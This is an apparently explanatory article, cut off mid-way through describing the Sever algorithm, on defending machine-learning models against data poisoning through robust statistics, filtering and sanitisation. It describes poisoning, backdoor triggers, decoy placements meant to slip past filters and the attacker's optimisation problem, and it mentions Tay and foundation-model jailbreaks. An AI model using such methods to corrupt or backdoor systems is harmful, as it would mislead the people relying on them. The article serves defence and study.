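# Defending machine learning against poisoned training data: robust statistics, feature selection and data sanitisation

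## What can an attacker do with training data, and where can a defender step in?

To train a machine-learning model, a developer collects a set of examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit those examples well. Much of this training data comes from strangers, such as people who report spam, write customer reviews or publish web pages anonymously. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observe in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker can inject data into such a system just by creating a user account. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to change what the model learns. Evasion attacks instead disguise the inputs to a finished model, without changing its training data.

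Defences against poisoning draw on two older fields, robust statistics and computer security. Since the 1960s, researchers in robust statistics have looked for ways to compute a quantity from data so that a minority of bad measurements cannot ruin the result. Security researchers assume a capable attacker who reacts to whatever the defender does. Because the two fields make different assumptions about where bad data come from, a guarantee that holds under one field's assumptions can fail under the other's.

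Security researchers encountered data poisoning well before deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and on detectors of malicious network traffic in 2009. *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) then set out a taxonomy of such attacks, using a popular spam filter as its running example. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) complain that many later papers treat 2014, the year of a famous result on fooling image classifiers, as the start of the whole field. The supply of data did change in that decade. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay, designed to learn language from its users, learned offensive statements from them. *Dataset Security for Machine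 Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes developers who collect data from the web automatically, so an attacker need only put corrupted material online and wait for a crawler. According to NIST, someone with limited financial resources could now control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists poisoning among the main threats to today's large general-purpose models, though it groups poisoning with very different attacks, such as prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

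### Why a few points can count for so much

Most training comes down to minimising an average. Each example has features $x_i$ (the measured properties, such as which words an email contains) and a label $y_i$ (spam or not). A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is on that example, and the algorithm looks for

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

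Practitioners often add a penalty on large parameters, which keeps the model from fitting accidents of the sample.

The weakness is easiest to see in the smallest possible model, a single number $\theta$ that summarises a list of incomes, with the squared error $(y_i-\theta)^2$ as the loss. The average squared error is smallest when $\theta$ is the mean. Suppose 99 people earn 30,000 and one false entry reads 30 million. The mean becomes 329,700, about eleven times what each of the 99 people earns. Every entry has the same weight, one hundredth, but its pull on $\theta$ is proportional to its distance from $\theta$, and the attacker chooses that distance for the false entry. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) write in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that a single outlier can shift the mean by any amount.

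Classifiers have the same problem in a milder form. A common choice of loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\langle\theta, x\rangle)$ with labels $y=\pm1$, which is zero for an example comfortably on the right side of the boundary and grows steadily the further the example lies on the wrong side. The loss has no upper limit, and a misfitting point's pull on the model grows with the size of its features. So unless something limits those features, even one poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily, as Steinhardt and colleagues note. In practice, features are usually limited: a pixel has a maximum brightness, and an email can only be so long before it looks absurd. Real attacks therefore tend to need more than one point, which makes these limits important to a defender.

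### What the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error across ordinary inputs. For example, a poisoned spam filter may junk invoices and invitations until its users switch it off. A targeted attack changes the output on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reads one particular stop sign as a speed limit but handles other signs correctly. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a face-recognition lock might work normally except that it identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as the director. NIST reports that researchers have poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the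 other attacks do, because someone must also present the trigger once the system is running.

Standard accuracy tests usually reveal indiscriminate poisoning, because its aim is to lower accuracy. Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave overall accuracy roughly unchanged, so a test set reveals them only if it happens to contain the target or the trigger. Mathematical guarantees on average loss have a similar limitation. A proof that poisoning can raise the average loss only slightly gives almost no assurance about one particular stop sign, since an error on a single input among a million barely changes the average.

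It is less clear how much indiscriminate attacks threaten large neural networks. Cinà and colleagues found in 2022 that the known indiscriminate attacks on deep networks required changing a large share of the training set, which they considered very demanding. They left open whether such attacks could seriously degrade these networks in practice.

### What the attacker knows and may change

Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) divides the attacker's possible knowledge into the training data, the way the system computes features, and the algorithm. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all three. An attacker with limited knowledge lacks the training data but collects a substitute set from a similar source and builds the attack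 against a copy of the system, hoping it will also work on the real one. Security writers also call attacks white-box when the attacker has full knowledge, black-box when the attacker has minimal knowledge, and grey-box for anything in between.

Steinhardt and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge, arguing that security should not depend on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. The assumption also makes for a harder test, and Xiao and colleagues use it to estimate an upper bound on the damage. This bound limits what a less informed attacker could do with the same method, but a better method might do more damage. The most demanding evaluations therefore use an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the specific defence in place.

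Attacks also differ in which parts of the training data the attacker can change. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, somebody else assigns or checks the labels, so the attacker can change only the features and must submit examples whose labels look right. This is often the case in malware detection. Companies collect samples with honeypots, which are machines left exposed on purpose, and label them with antivirus software, so the attacker has to craft files that the software will label as the attack requires. In collaborative spam filtering, an attacker can control both features and labels, because anyone with an account on the same mail system can manipulate the emails in their own inbox and report them as they please.

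Adding points is also much easier than replacing them. Systems take in new reviews and feedback all day, whereas to alter a record that the defender already holds, the attacker must first break into the system. (If the defender outsources training altogether, the attacker may be the trainer, and defences that work on the data have nothing to hold on to.)

The last item is the attacker's budget, or poisoning rate $\epsilon$, which is the fraction of the training set the attacker controls. Not all papers calculate it the same way. Steinhardt and colleagues start with $n$ clean points and let the attacker add $\epsilon n$ more, so their 30% means 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, or about 23% of the full training set. At 3%, the two conventions hardly differ.

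### Two models of contamination

Statisticians compress the threat model into a short rule for how bad data arise. In the older rule, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, every data point comes from a mixture

$$P = (1-\epsilon)\,X + \epsilon N,$$

where $X$ is the honest distribution and $N$ is any distribution the attacker likes. One can picture a biased coin for each point: with probability $\epsilon$ it comes from the attacker's source, otherwise from the honest one. The attacker may pick $N$ with the algorithm and the honest distribution in mind, but must do so before the honest draws exist and cannot take any of them away. The number of bad points is itself random. With 1,000 points and $\epsilon = 0.05$ it averages 50 and will usually fall somewhere between 36 and 64.

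The strong contamination model drops these restrictions. After $n$ clean points are drawn, the attacker inspects all of them and replaces up to $\epsilon n$ with arbitrary points. The algorithm receives the resulting $n$ points with no indication of which ones were replaced.

An attacker who can delete data points can make an easy estimation problem impossible. Diakonikolas and Kane give an extreme example, a distribution in which one value, equal to the mean, comes up with probability $\epsilon$ and no other value ever repeats. Without an attacker, the defender can find the mean by drawing samples until a value appears twice. An attacker who can delete an $\epsilon$ fraction of the sample removes the copies, and with them all information about the mean, so no algorithm can recover it. Robust estimation is possible only if the defender can assume something about the honest data, such as a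 bounded spread.

| | Sees the clean data first | Can remove clean points | Number of bad points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's model | No | No | Random, $\epsilon n$ on average |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Yes | No | $\epsilon n$ on top of $n$ clean ones |
| Strong contamination | Yes | Yes | At most $\epsilon n$ out of $n$ |

A guarantee under strong contamination carries over to Huber's model with almost no loss. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that, for large samples, a strong attacker with a budget only slightly above $\epsilon$ can reproduce what Huber's mixture would have generated, except with negligible probability. A guarantee under Huber's model does not always hold under strong contamination, and for some tasks the gap is wide. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) establishes sharp separations between attackers who see the data and attackers who must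 choose their corruptions beforehand. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) treats a narrower model in which the features stay clean and the attacker corrupts only the responses, the numbers that the model should predict. This is roughly a statistical version of the label-flip attack.

Deciding which row of the table fits a real case takes judgement. Someone who poisons web pages can read much of the other public data, so foresight is a realistic assumption. Deleting other people's pages is much harder, so the middle row is probably the closest fit. Theorists tend to prove results for the bottom row because those results also cover the other rows, though they may be somewhat too pessimistic.

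### The contest as an optimisation problem

Put together, the attacker's problem has two levels, one inside the other. In slightly simplified notation from Cinà and colleagues, an indiscriminate attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(V, \theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p,\, \theta).$$

The right-hand side is the defender's ordinary training run on the clean data $D$ and the poison $D_p$. On the left-hand side, the attacker varies $D_p$ within the permitted changes to maximise the trained model's loss on clean examples $V$. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss on the chosen input paired with the wrong answer they want. For a backdoor, the inputs in this loss carry the trigger.

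Good attacks take a lot of computation to find because model training is nested inside the attacker's search. To score one candidate set of poison, the attacker has to train a model on it, and to improve the set, the attacker has to work out how the trained model would change in response. For simple models with a single optimum, the inner training problem can be solved exactly. For neural networks, researchers approximate it, for example by following a few steps of training and differentiating through them. Even choosing the best labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. When a defence survives a published attack, the experiment therefore measures only the damage from the best poison somebody managed to find, and the worst possible poison may do much more damage.

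The formula leaves out the defender's choice of training procedure, which comes before the attack. The attacker is assumed to have perfect knowledge, and so knows this procedure when choosing the poison. A good defence is therefore a procedure whose worst-case result over all permitted poison is tolerable, and a filter that stops earlier attacks may not meet that standard.

### Where a defender can step in

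The defender can limit what poison the attacker may add or change the inner training step. A toy calculation illustrates the effect of limiting the poison. Suppose a dataset has 95 honest values with an average of 0.5 and 5 poisoned ones. If the system accepts any number and the attacker enters 1,000 for each poisoned value, the mean rises to about 50. If the system rejects everything outside the range 0 to 1, the attacker can raise the mean to at most 0.525.

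A defender can first intervene when the data is collected. Access controls, records of where each item came from, and checks that nobody has altered it since all reduce $\epsilon$ before any statistical analysis. The defender may also set aside a trusted set, a small collection of verified examples, to compare the rest against. The next step is feature selection, the choice of which measured properties the model may use. Discarding a property stops the attacker from influencing the model through it, but if the defender uses the training data to choose which properties to keep, the attacker can influence that choice too.

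Sanitisation means finding suspicious examples and removing or relabelling them before the final training run. Formally, the defender fixes a feasible set $F$ and trains only on $(D \cup D_p) \cap F$. The method relies on poisoned examples looking different from honest ones. NIST says they typically do, but an attacker who knows the filter will try to make them look the same.

The defender can also leave the data unchanged and alter the training objective, for instance by dropping the examples with the largest losses from the average, or by replacing the average with an estimator that a minority of points cannot shift much. Another option is to train several models and combine their predictions by vote. If each model is trained on a separate part of the data, a poisoned example can influence only one of them, and the attacker has to corrupt enough models to change the result.

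Other defences act after training, when any poisoned data has already affected the model. They inspect the network for signs of tampering, try to reconstruct a hidden trigger, or screen out inputs that contain one. These defences mostly address backdoors.

The earlier interventions depend on one another. For example, a filter that removes points far from the average must first compute that average from data the attacker has already poisoned.

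## How can an average be estimated when some of the data are hostile?

Suppose ten thermometers measure the same room. Nine read 10 degrees, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, reads 1,000. The mean is 109. The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 10. The median stays at 10 however high the attacker sets the false reading.

Statisticians describe this difference with the influence function and the breakdown point. The influence function gives the effect of a very small amount of contamination at one chosen value. Write $T(P)$ for the result of an estimator on a distribution $P$, and $\Delta_x$ for a distribution with all its weight on the value $x$. Then

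$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-t)P + t\Delta_x\big) - T(P)}{t},$$

which is the shift in the estimate per unit of contamination placed at $x$. For the mean it equals $x-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the true mean, and so has no upper limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) it never exceeds 1.25, wherever $x$ lies. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore moves that median by about 0.0125 at most.

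The breakdown point measures an estimator's resistance to large amounts of contamination. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) defines it as the smallest fraction of noise that can make an estimator arbitrarily bad. One bad data point can ruin the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is practically zero in a large sample. The median's is one half, which is the highest possible for an estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data. An attacker who controls half the data can submit a shifted copy of the honest half, and the data don't reveal which half is the original.

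Two other estimators sit between the mean and the median. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Huber's estimator, from the same 1964 paper as his contamination model, minimises a sum of losses as the mean does, but with a loss that grows more slowly for distant points:

$$\rho_k(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le k\\ k|r| - k^2/2 & \text{if } |r|>k,\end{cases}$$

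where $r$ is a point's distance from the estimate. Up to distance $k$, a point pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance. Beyond $k$, every point pulls with the same force. With $k=1.5$, the thermometer readings balance where $9(\theta-10)=1.5$, so the estimate $\theta$ is 10.17 however high the false reading goes. A very small $k$ gives the median and a very large $k$ gives the mean.

| Estimator | Result for the ten thermometers | Largest influence on standard normal data | Breakdown point in large samples |
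|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 109 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 10 | 1.60 | 10% |
| Huber's estimator, $k=1.5$ | 10.17 | 1.73 | 50% |
| Median | 10 | 1.25 | 50% |

Huber showed that, for a suitable $k$, his estimator has the smallest worst-case variance when the contamination is symmetric around the true value. Symmetry is a more realistic assumption for faulty instruments than for attackers, who have good reason to push the estimate in one direction.

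### The error that no method removes

An estimator below its breakdown point can still be badly wrong. Suppose 5% of a large dataset is poison, all of it far to the right, and the rest is standard normal. Half of the dataset lies below the median, so $0.5/0.95$, or 52.6%, of the clean data does too. This makes the median too high by 0.066 standard deviations. With 49% poison, the median sits at the 98th percentile of the clean data, about two standard deviations too high, although it has not formally broken down.

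More data does not eliminate the error an attacker can cause. If two normal distributions have means 0.132 apart, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can make them indistinguishable. When the honest data comes from the left-hand distribution, the attacker adds points where the right-hand one is denser, and vice versa, so that both cases produce exactly the same mixture. Any estimate then lies at least 0.066 from one of the two possible means, so no method can do better than the median in the worst case. Diakonikolas and Kane state the general result that any estimator of a normal mean has an error of order $\epsilon$ even under Huber's model, however large the sample. Without an attacker, the error would shrink towards zero as the data accumulated.

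The median works well here because the normal distribution is symmetric, so its median and mean are equal. In skewed data such as incomes, the two differ even without tampering, so the trimmed mean is the safer estimate of the mean.

### Why many dimensions are harder

An email may be represented by thousands of word counts, so the average of many emails is a vector with thousands of coordinates. The usual measure of error is the straight-line distance between the estimated average and the true one.

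In one example, the honest data have 100 independent coordinates, each standard normal. Their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together, is the identity matrix, so the data have variance 1 in every direction. The honest mean is the zero vector, but the defender does not know this. An attacker controls 5% of the data and puts all of it at the point whose coordinates all equal 1. That point is at distance $\sqrt{100}=10$ from the honest mean, so the attack moves the overall mean by $0.05\times 10 = 0.5$.

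A filter that removes points unusually far from the mean would catch poison at distance 100 but not at distance 10. A clean point's squared distance from the mean is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so clean points also lie about 10 away, nearly all of them between 8 and 12. A cut-off strict enough to remove the poison at distance 10 would remove clean data too.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an even larger error than the mean here. In every coordinate, 5% of the values equal 1 and pull the median up by 0.066. Over 100 coordinates, these errors combine to $0.066\times\sqrt{100}=0.66$. In general, the error is of order $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, so with 10,000 coordinates the same share of poison could cause ten times the error.

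The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, has the same weakness. A computer can find it quickly, and its breakdown point is one half. Every data point pulls on it with equal force. The poisoned points all pull one way, while the honest points lie about 10 away in all directions, so their pulls nearly cancel. The honest points balance the poisoned ones only after the estimate has moved about 0.53. Lai and colleagues prove that the geometric median's error can also grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$. Maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a distribution, does not help, because for normal data with known covariance it gives the mean.

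For normal data, John Tukey's median has an error of order $\epsilon$ in any number of dimensions. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any flat boundary through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Its error stays small because the ordinary median of the data projected onto any single direction is a good estimate of the projected mean, and the Tukey median has to be roughly consistent with all these estimates at once. But computing it is NP-hard in general. A related method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe works through a grid of directions whose number grows exponentially with $d$, and even $2^d$ directions would be more than $10^{30}$ in 100 dimensions.

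For about four decades, therefore, nobody could run the accurate methods in high dimensions, and the error of the fast methods grew with $\sqrt d$.

### The algorithms of 2016

Two groups independently found efficient algorithms, meaning ones whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the number of samples and dimensions. For normal data with identity covariance, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) proves a dimension-independent error of order $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ under strong contamination. Lai and colleagues proved an error of order $\epsilon\sqrt{\log d}$ under Huber-style contamination. This error grows very slowly with the dimension, and their results also cover distributions with much heavier tails than the normal.

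The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues relies on the fact that a defender can estimate the mean well without finding every poisoned point. If an attacker scatters 5,000 points at distance 10 in random directions among 95,000 clean ones, it may be impossible to identify them with any test, but their effects mostly cancel and they move the mean by only about 0.007. To move the mean far, the attacker must place many points in roughly the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

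The size of the trace follows from a short calculation. Put the honest mean at zero, and suppose that a fraction $\epsilon$ of poison moves the overall mean by $\delta$ along some direction $v$. The honest points contribute nothing to this shift on average, so the poisoned points must lie on average at $\delta/\epsilon$ along $v$. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The poison therefore contributes at least

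$$\epsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon}$$

to the average squared position along $v$, and the variance in that direction rises by about this much. A smaller group of attackers has to stand further out to achieve the same shift, and so adds more variance.

In the 100-dimensional example, $\delta^2/\epsilon = 0.25/0.05 = 5$. The exact variance along the attacked direction is the honest share, plus any spread within the poison, plus a term for the gap between the two groups:

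$$(1-\epsilon)\cdot 1 + \epsilon\cdot 0 + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\cdot 10^2 = 0.95 + 0 + 4.75 = 5.7.$$

None of the poisoned points is unusually far from the centre, but together they raise the variance in one direction from 1 to nearly 6.

Conversely, if no direction has a variance above $1+\lambda$, poison cannot have moved the mean by much more than $\sqrt{\epsilon\lambda}$, plus a small allowance for clean points the attacker deleted. The defender can therefore tell that the mean is acceptable without knowing which points are bad.

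### The filter, step by step

The basic filter for normal data with identity covariance runs as follows.

1. Discard any points so far from the rest that an honest point could hardly be there.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction $v$ with the largest variance. In linear algebra this is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue. Standard software finds both quickly.
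4. If that variance is close to 1, return the mean and stop.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along $v$. Find a cut-off beyond which there are far more points than a normal distribution would put there, remove the points beyond it, and go back to step 2.

Such a cut-off must exist whenever the variance is too large, because if the tails along $v$ were about as thin as a normal distribution's at every distance, the variance could not be far above 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues set the cut-off where the share of points beyond it is several times what clean data would produce, so most of the points removed are poisoned. Each round may also remove some clean points, but the remaining set moves steadily closer to the clean sample.

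Suppose the example contains 100,000 points, 5,000 of them poisoned. The sample mean lies 0.5 from the honest mean, and the direction of greatest variance, with variance 5.7, points towards the poison. Measured along this direction from the sample mean, the honest points form a bell curve centred at −0.5, and the poisoned points sit at 9.5. With a cut-off at 5, the filter removes all 5,000 poisoned points and on average less than one honest point. In the next round every direction has a variance near 1, so the filter stops and returns the mean. The remaining error is about 0.03, which is ordinary sampling error for 95,000 points in 100 dimensions.

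An attacker who knows the filter would not place the poison so far out. If the filter tolerates an excess variance of order $\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is 0.15 at a 5% poisoning rate, the attacker can put the poison only about 1.7 out along $v$, well within the range of the clean points. This moves the mean by 0.087. The theorems leave constant factors unspecified, so this figure shows the scale of the shift rather than a guaranteed limit. If the honest data meet the theorem's assumptions, the guarantee holds for every placement of the poison and so covers adaptive attacks.

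An attacker can also delete points. Removing the lowest 5% of a standard normal sample raises its mean by about 0.11 and leaves no outliers to find. It also lowers the variance, which can hide some of the increase caused by added poison. The proofs therefore require the honest sample to be stable, meaning that removing any $\epsilon$ fraction of it barely changes its mean or variance in any direction. Diakonikolas and Kane wrote in 2019 that every known robust mean algorithm relies on this condition or a variant of it. A normal sample needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ points, or about 40,000 in the example, to satisfy it with high probability.

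### Decoys, and why the filter repeats

The direction with the largest variance may not be the direction in which the mean has moved. Lai and colleagues describe a decoy attack that exploits this. In the same example, the attacker places 0.5% of the data on a line through the honest mean, half at +10 and half at −10. These points cancel, so they do not move the mean, but they raise the variance along the line to 1.45. The attacker puts the other 4.5% at distance 3 in a perpendicular direction, which shifts the mean by 0.135 but raises the variance in that direction only to about 1.34. The direction with the largest variance is therefore the line through the decoys.

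The filter still works because it repeats. The first round removes the decoys, which are extreme along their own line. The line with the real shift then has the largest variance. Nearly 6% of the points lie more than 2.5 from the mean along that line, compared with little more than 1% in clean data.

Lai and colleagues solve the same problem by repeatedly halving the space. After removing or shrinking distant points, they compute the covariance and separate the half of the directions with the largest variances from the half with the smallest. In the low-variance half, the poison cannot have moved the mean far, so the plain average is accurate enough. They repeat the procedure within the high-variance half until one dimension is left, and take the median there. For 100 dimensions this takes about seven rounds. The errors from different rounds are perpendicular, so their squares add, and about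 $\log d$ rounds produce the factor $\sqrt{\log d}$. They report that their implementation handled 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a laptop.

Klivans and colleagues had already used the top direction to find outliers in 2009, when learning linear classifiers from maliciously altered data. Their removal step was cruder, so the errors grew with the logarithm of the dimension. More recent defences run a similar test on the internal representations of neural networks.

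### When the honest data are less tidy

A sharp cut-off works because normally distributed data have very thin tails. If the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, clean points may also lie far out, and no cut-off is sure to remove mostly poisoned points. A randomised filter instead takes the most extreme $\epsilon$ share of points along $v$ and removes each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean. In expectation it removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones, though in an unlucky run it may remove too many clean points. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) proves that a filter for such data reaches an error of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ with probability at least two thirds.

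The defender can also lower the weights of suspicious points instead of removing them, which makes the procedure deterministic. Diakonikolas and Kane report that this tends to be slower than the randomised version, which usually finished after a few rounds on real datasets with added outliers.

So far the defender has known the honest covariance. Without it, a variance of 5.7 might be ordinary for that direction. For normally distributed data, Diakonikolas and colleagues first estimate the covariance robustly. They subtract samples in pairs, which cancels the unknown mean but can double the share of contaminated points. The covariance is then the average of the products of coordinates, which a filter can also estimate. The number of products grows with $d^2$, and so does the number of samples needed. In 100 dimensions, the requirement rises from the order of 40,000 samples to the order of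 4 million.

The filter also needs a value for $\epsilon$, which a real defender can only guess. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a range of guesses and choosing among the results using samples held back from the estimation. The theoretical loss from this is small.

A harder problem is that honest data can also produce excess variance. If 5% of a company's honest emails are in another language, they may form a tight group in one direction, as the poison does in the example. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the honest data have no such group. If the data do contain one, the filter may remove it first.

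### How small can the error be?

The achievable error depends mainly on how thin the tails of the honest data are. Thinner tails allow a smaller error because extreme poisoned points are easier to distinguish from honest ones. The table gives rates up to constant factors, with their values at a 5% poisoning rate to show the scale. The first four rows assume identity covariance.

| Honest data | Best possible error | Error of known efficient algorithms | At $\epsilon=0.05$ |
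|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, attacker only adds points | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | 0.05 |
| Normal, attacker replaces points | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ | 0.05 against 0.087 |
| Tails no heavier than normal | $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ | $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ | 0.087 |
| Bounded fourth moments | $\epsilon^{3/4}$ | $\epsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.11 |
| Variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction | $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$ | $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$ | $0.22\,\sigma$ |

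The error in the last row is much larger than in the first because honest data may include rare, extreme values. For example, insurance claims can include many small claims and a few very large ones. A distribution with variance around $\sigma^2$ may have 5% of its points at $\sigma/\sqrt{0.05}$, about 4.5 standard deviations from the rest. These points contribute $0.05\times 4.5\,\sigma \approx 0.22\,\sigma$ to the true mean. An attacker can delete them, or invent them where none existed, and no algorithm can determine which version of the data is honest, so none can avoid an error of this order. Halving the poisoning rate $\epsilon$ lowers the error in the last row by only 29%, whereas it halves the best possible error for normal data.

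In the second row, efficient algorithms do not match the best achievable error. An exponential-time method reaches an error of order $\epsilon$ even when the attacker replaces points, and the filter's error is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ of that. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives an efficient algorithm that removes this factor when the attacker can only add points. After filtering, the algorithm exhaustively searches the few directions that still have suspicious variance and uses the plain average in the rest. The search is feasible only because there are very few such directions.

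There is evidence that the gap is real for attackers who also delete points. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a lower bound in the statistical query model, where an algorithm can obtain only approximate averages of functions of the data. In this model, any improvement on an error of $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ takes more than polynomial time. The filter relies largely on averages such as the covariance, so the model represents similar methods reasonably well. But a fast algorithm that uses the data in some other way might still do better.

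This gap matters little to a defender, because the factor $\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ is only 1.7 at a 5% poisoning rate and 2.6 at 0.1%. The gap matters more when the defender knows that only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates of the mean are nonzero, but not which ones. In principle, the required number of samples then grows in proportion to $k$. Known efficient algorithms need a number proportional to $k^2$, and a lower bound in the same query model suggests that fast algorithms cannot avoid this. With 100 nonzero coordinates, they could need 100 times as much data.

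### When most of the data are hostile

All these methods assume that most points are honest. That can be true of a whole dataset but false for a small part of it. An attacker who supplies 100 of a million documents poisons only 0.01% of the dataset, but if all 100 mention a small company that only 50 honest documents mention, two thirds of the documents that mention the company are hostile.

When the honest share $\alpha$ is one half or less, no method can guarantee a single correct estimate. If $\alpha$ is 20%, the attacker can make four shifted copies of the honest data, and the defender can't tell which of the five groups is honest. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) therefore pursue a weaker goal, list-decodable estimation. Their algorithm returns a short list of candidate means, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the true mean.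 The list needs at least five entries in this example, and its length should depend only on $\alpha$, not on the number of dimensions or samples.

For honest data with variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, Charikar and colleagues reach an error of order $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors. The variance calculation behind the filter explains this scale. A group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data and lies at distance $a$ from the overall mean adds about $\alpha a^2$ to the variance, which stays within $\sigma^2$ only if $a$ is at most $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$. The honest group can blend into the rest of the data up to this distance, beyond which an algorithm can start to separate it as a cluster. With 20% honest data, the distance is about 2.2 standard deviations. This is rough compared with the 0.22 in the table above, but it does not get worse as the dimension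 grows.

A defender can use a trusted set to choose a single answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect that on the order of $\log m$ verified points are enough to choose among $m$ candidates, so a defender might check a few dozen examples by hand and then use a large, mostly worthless collection. Conversely, they show that if a problem is solvable with $k$ verified points, the defender can build a list by drawing random groups of $k$ points from the untrusted data and computing an answer from each. After about $(1/\alpha)^k$ draws, one group is likely to contain only honest points. With 20% honest data and $k=3$, this takes about 125 draws.

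The same method can find clusters in data that nobody has attacked. If a dataset mixes several populations, an algorithm can treat each in turn as the honest data and the others as hostile. Charikar and colleagues show that this recovers the populations when their means are more than about $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$ apart, where $\alpha$ is the smallest population's share of the data. They also show that it still works when the mixture contains hostile points.

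More recent work asks whether a longer list can buy a better answer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that it can for normal data with identity covariance. For any desired accuracy $r$, there is a list with one entry within $r$ of the true mean, and its length is at most

$$\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{r^2}\right)\right).$$

The list's length does not depend on the dimension, but it grows very quickly as $r$ shrinks. If the unspecified constant were 1 and 10% of the data were honest, the bound would be about 200 candidates for an accuracy of one standard deviation and more than a billion for half a standard deviation. The algorithm also needs many samples and a long running time. Both include the dimension raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of the list length, and another term that is roughly exponential in the list length.

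## How is a robust average used to train a model?

Most models learn by gradient descent. The computer starts with some parameters $\theta_0$ and works out a gradient for every training example. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest and how steep the rise is. The computer averages these gradients, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats:

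$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(\theta_t; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Large models usually average over a small random batch instead of the whole dataset.

The training data enter this formula only through an average, so poisoned data can affect the model only by moving that average. A defender can therefore keep the same model and loss but replace the average with a robust estimate, such as the mean of the points that remain after filtering along the direction of greatest variance.

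The filter then examines gradients instead of data points. For a linear model with squared error, an example's gradient is proportional to $x_i(\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-y_i)$, its features multiplied by the model's error on it. If an email full of typical spam words is labelled "legitimate", its features and its label are each ordinary, but the combination produces a large error and an unusual gradient. A test on gradients can therefore catch poison that a test on features misses.

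### Sever: train, filter, retrain

Filtering at every step would be slow. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) found that one pass of the filter took longer than a gradient step and that most passes removed nothing. Their algorithm, Sever, therefore finishes training before it looks for outliers.

1. Train the model in the usual way on all remaining examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
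3. Find the direction $v$ along which these centred gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the gradients as its rows.
4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's position along $v$.
5. If the total score is no higher than clean data could produce, return the model. Otherwise draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every example that reaches it, and go back to step 1.

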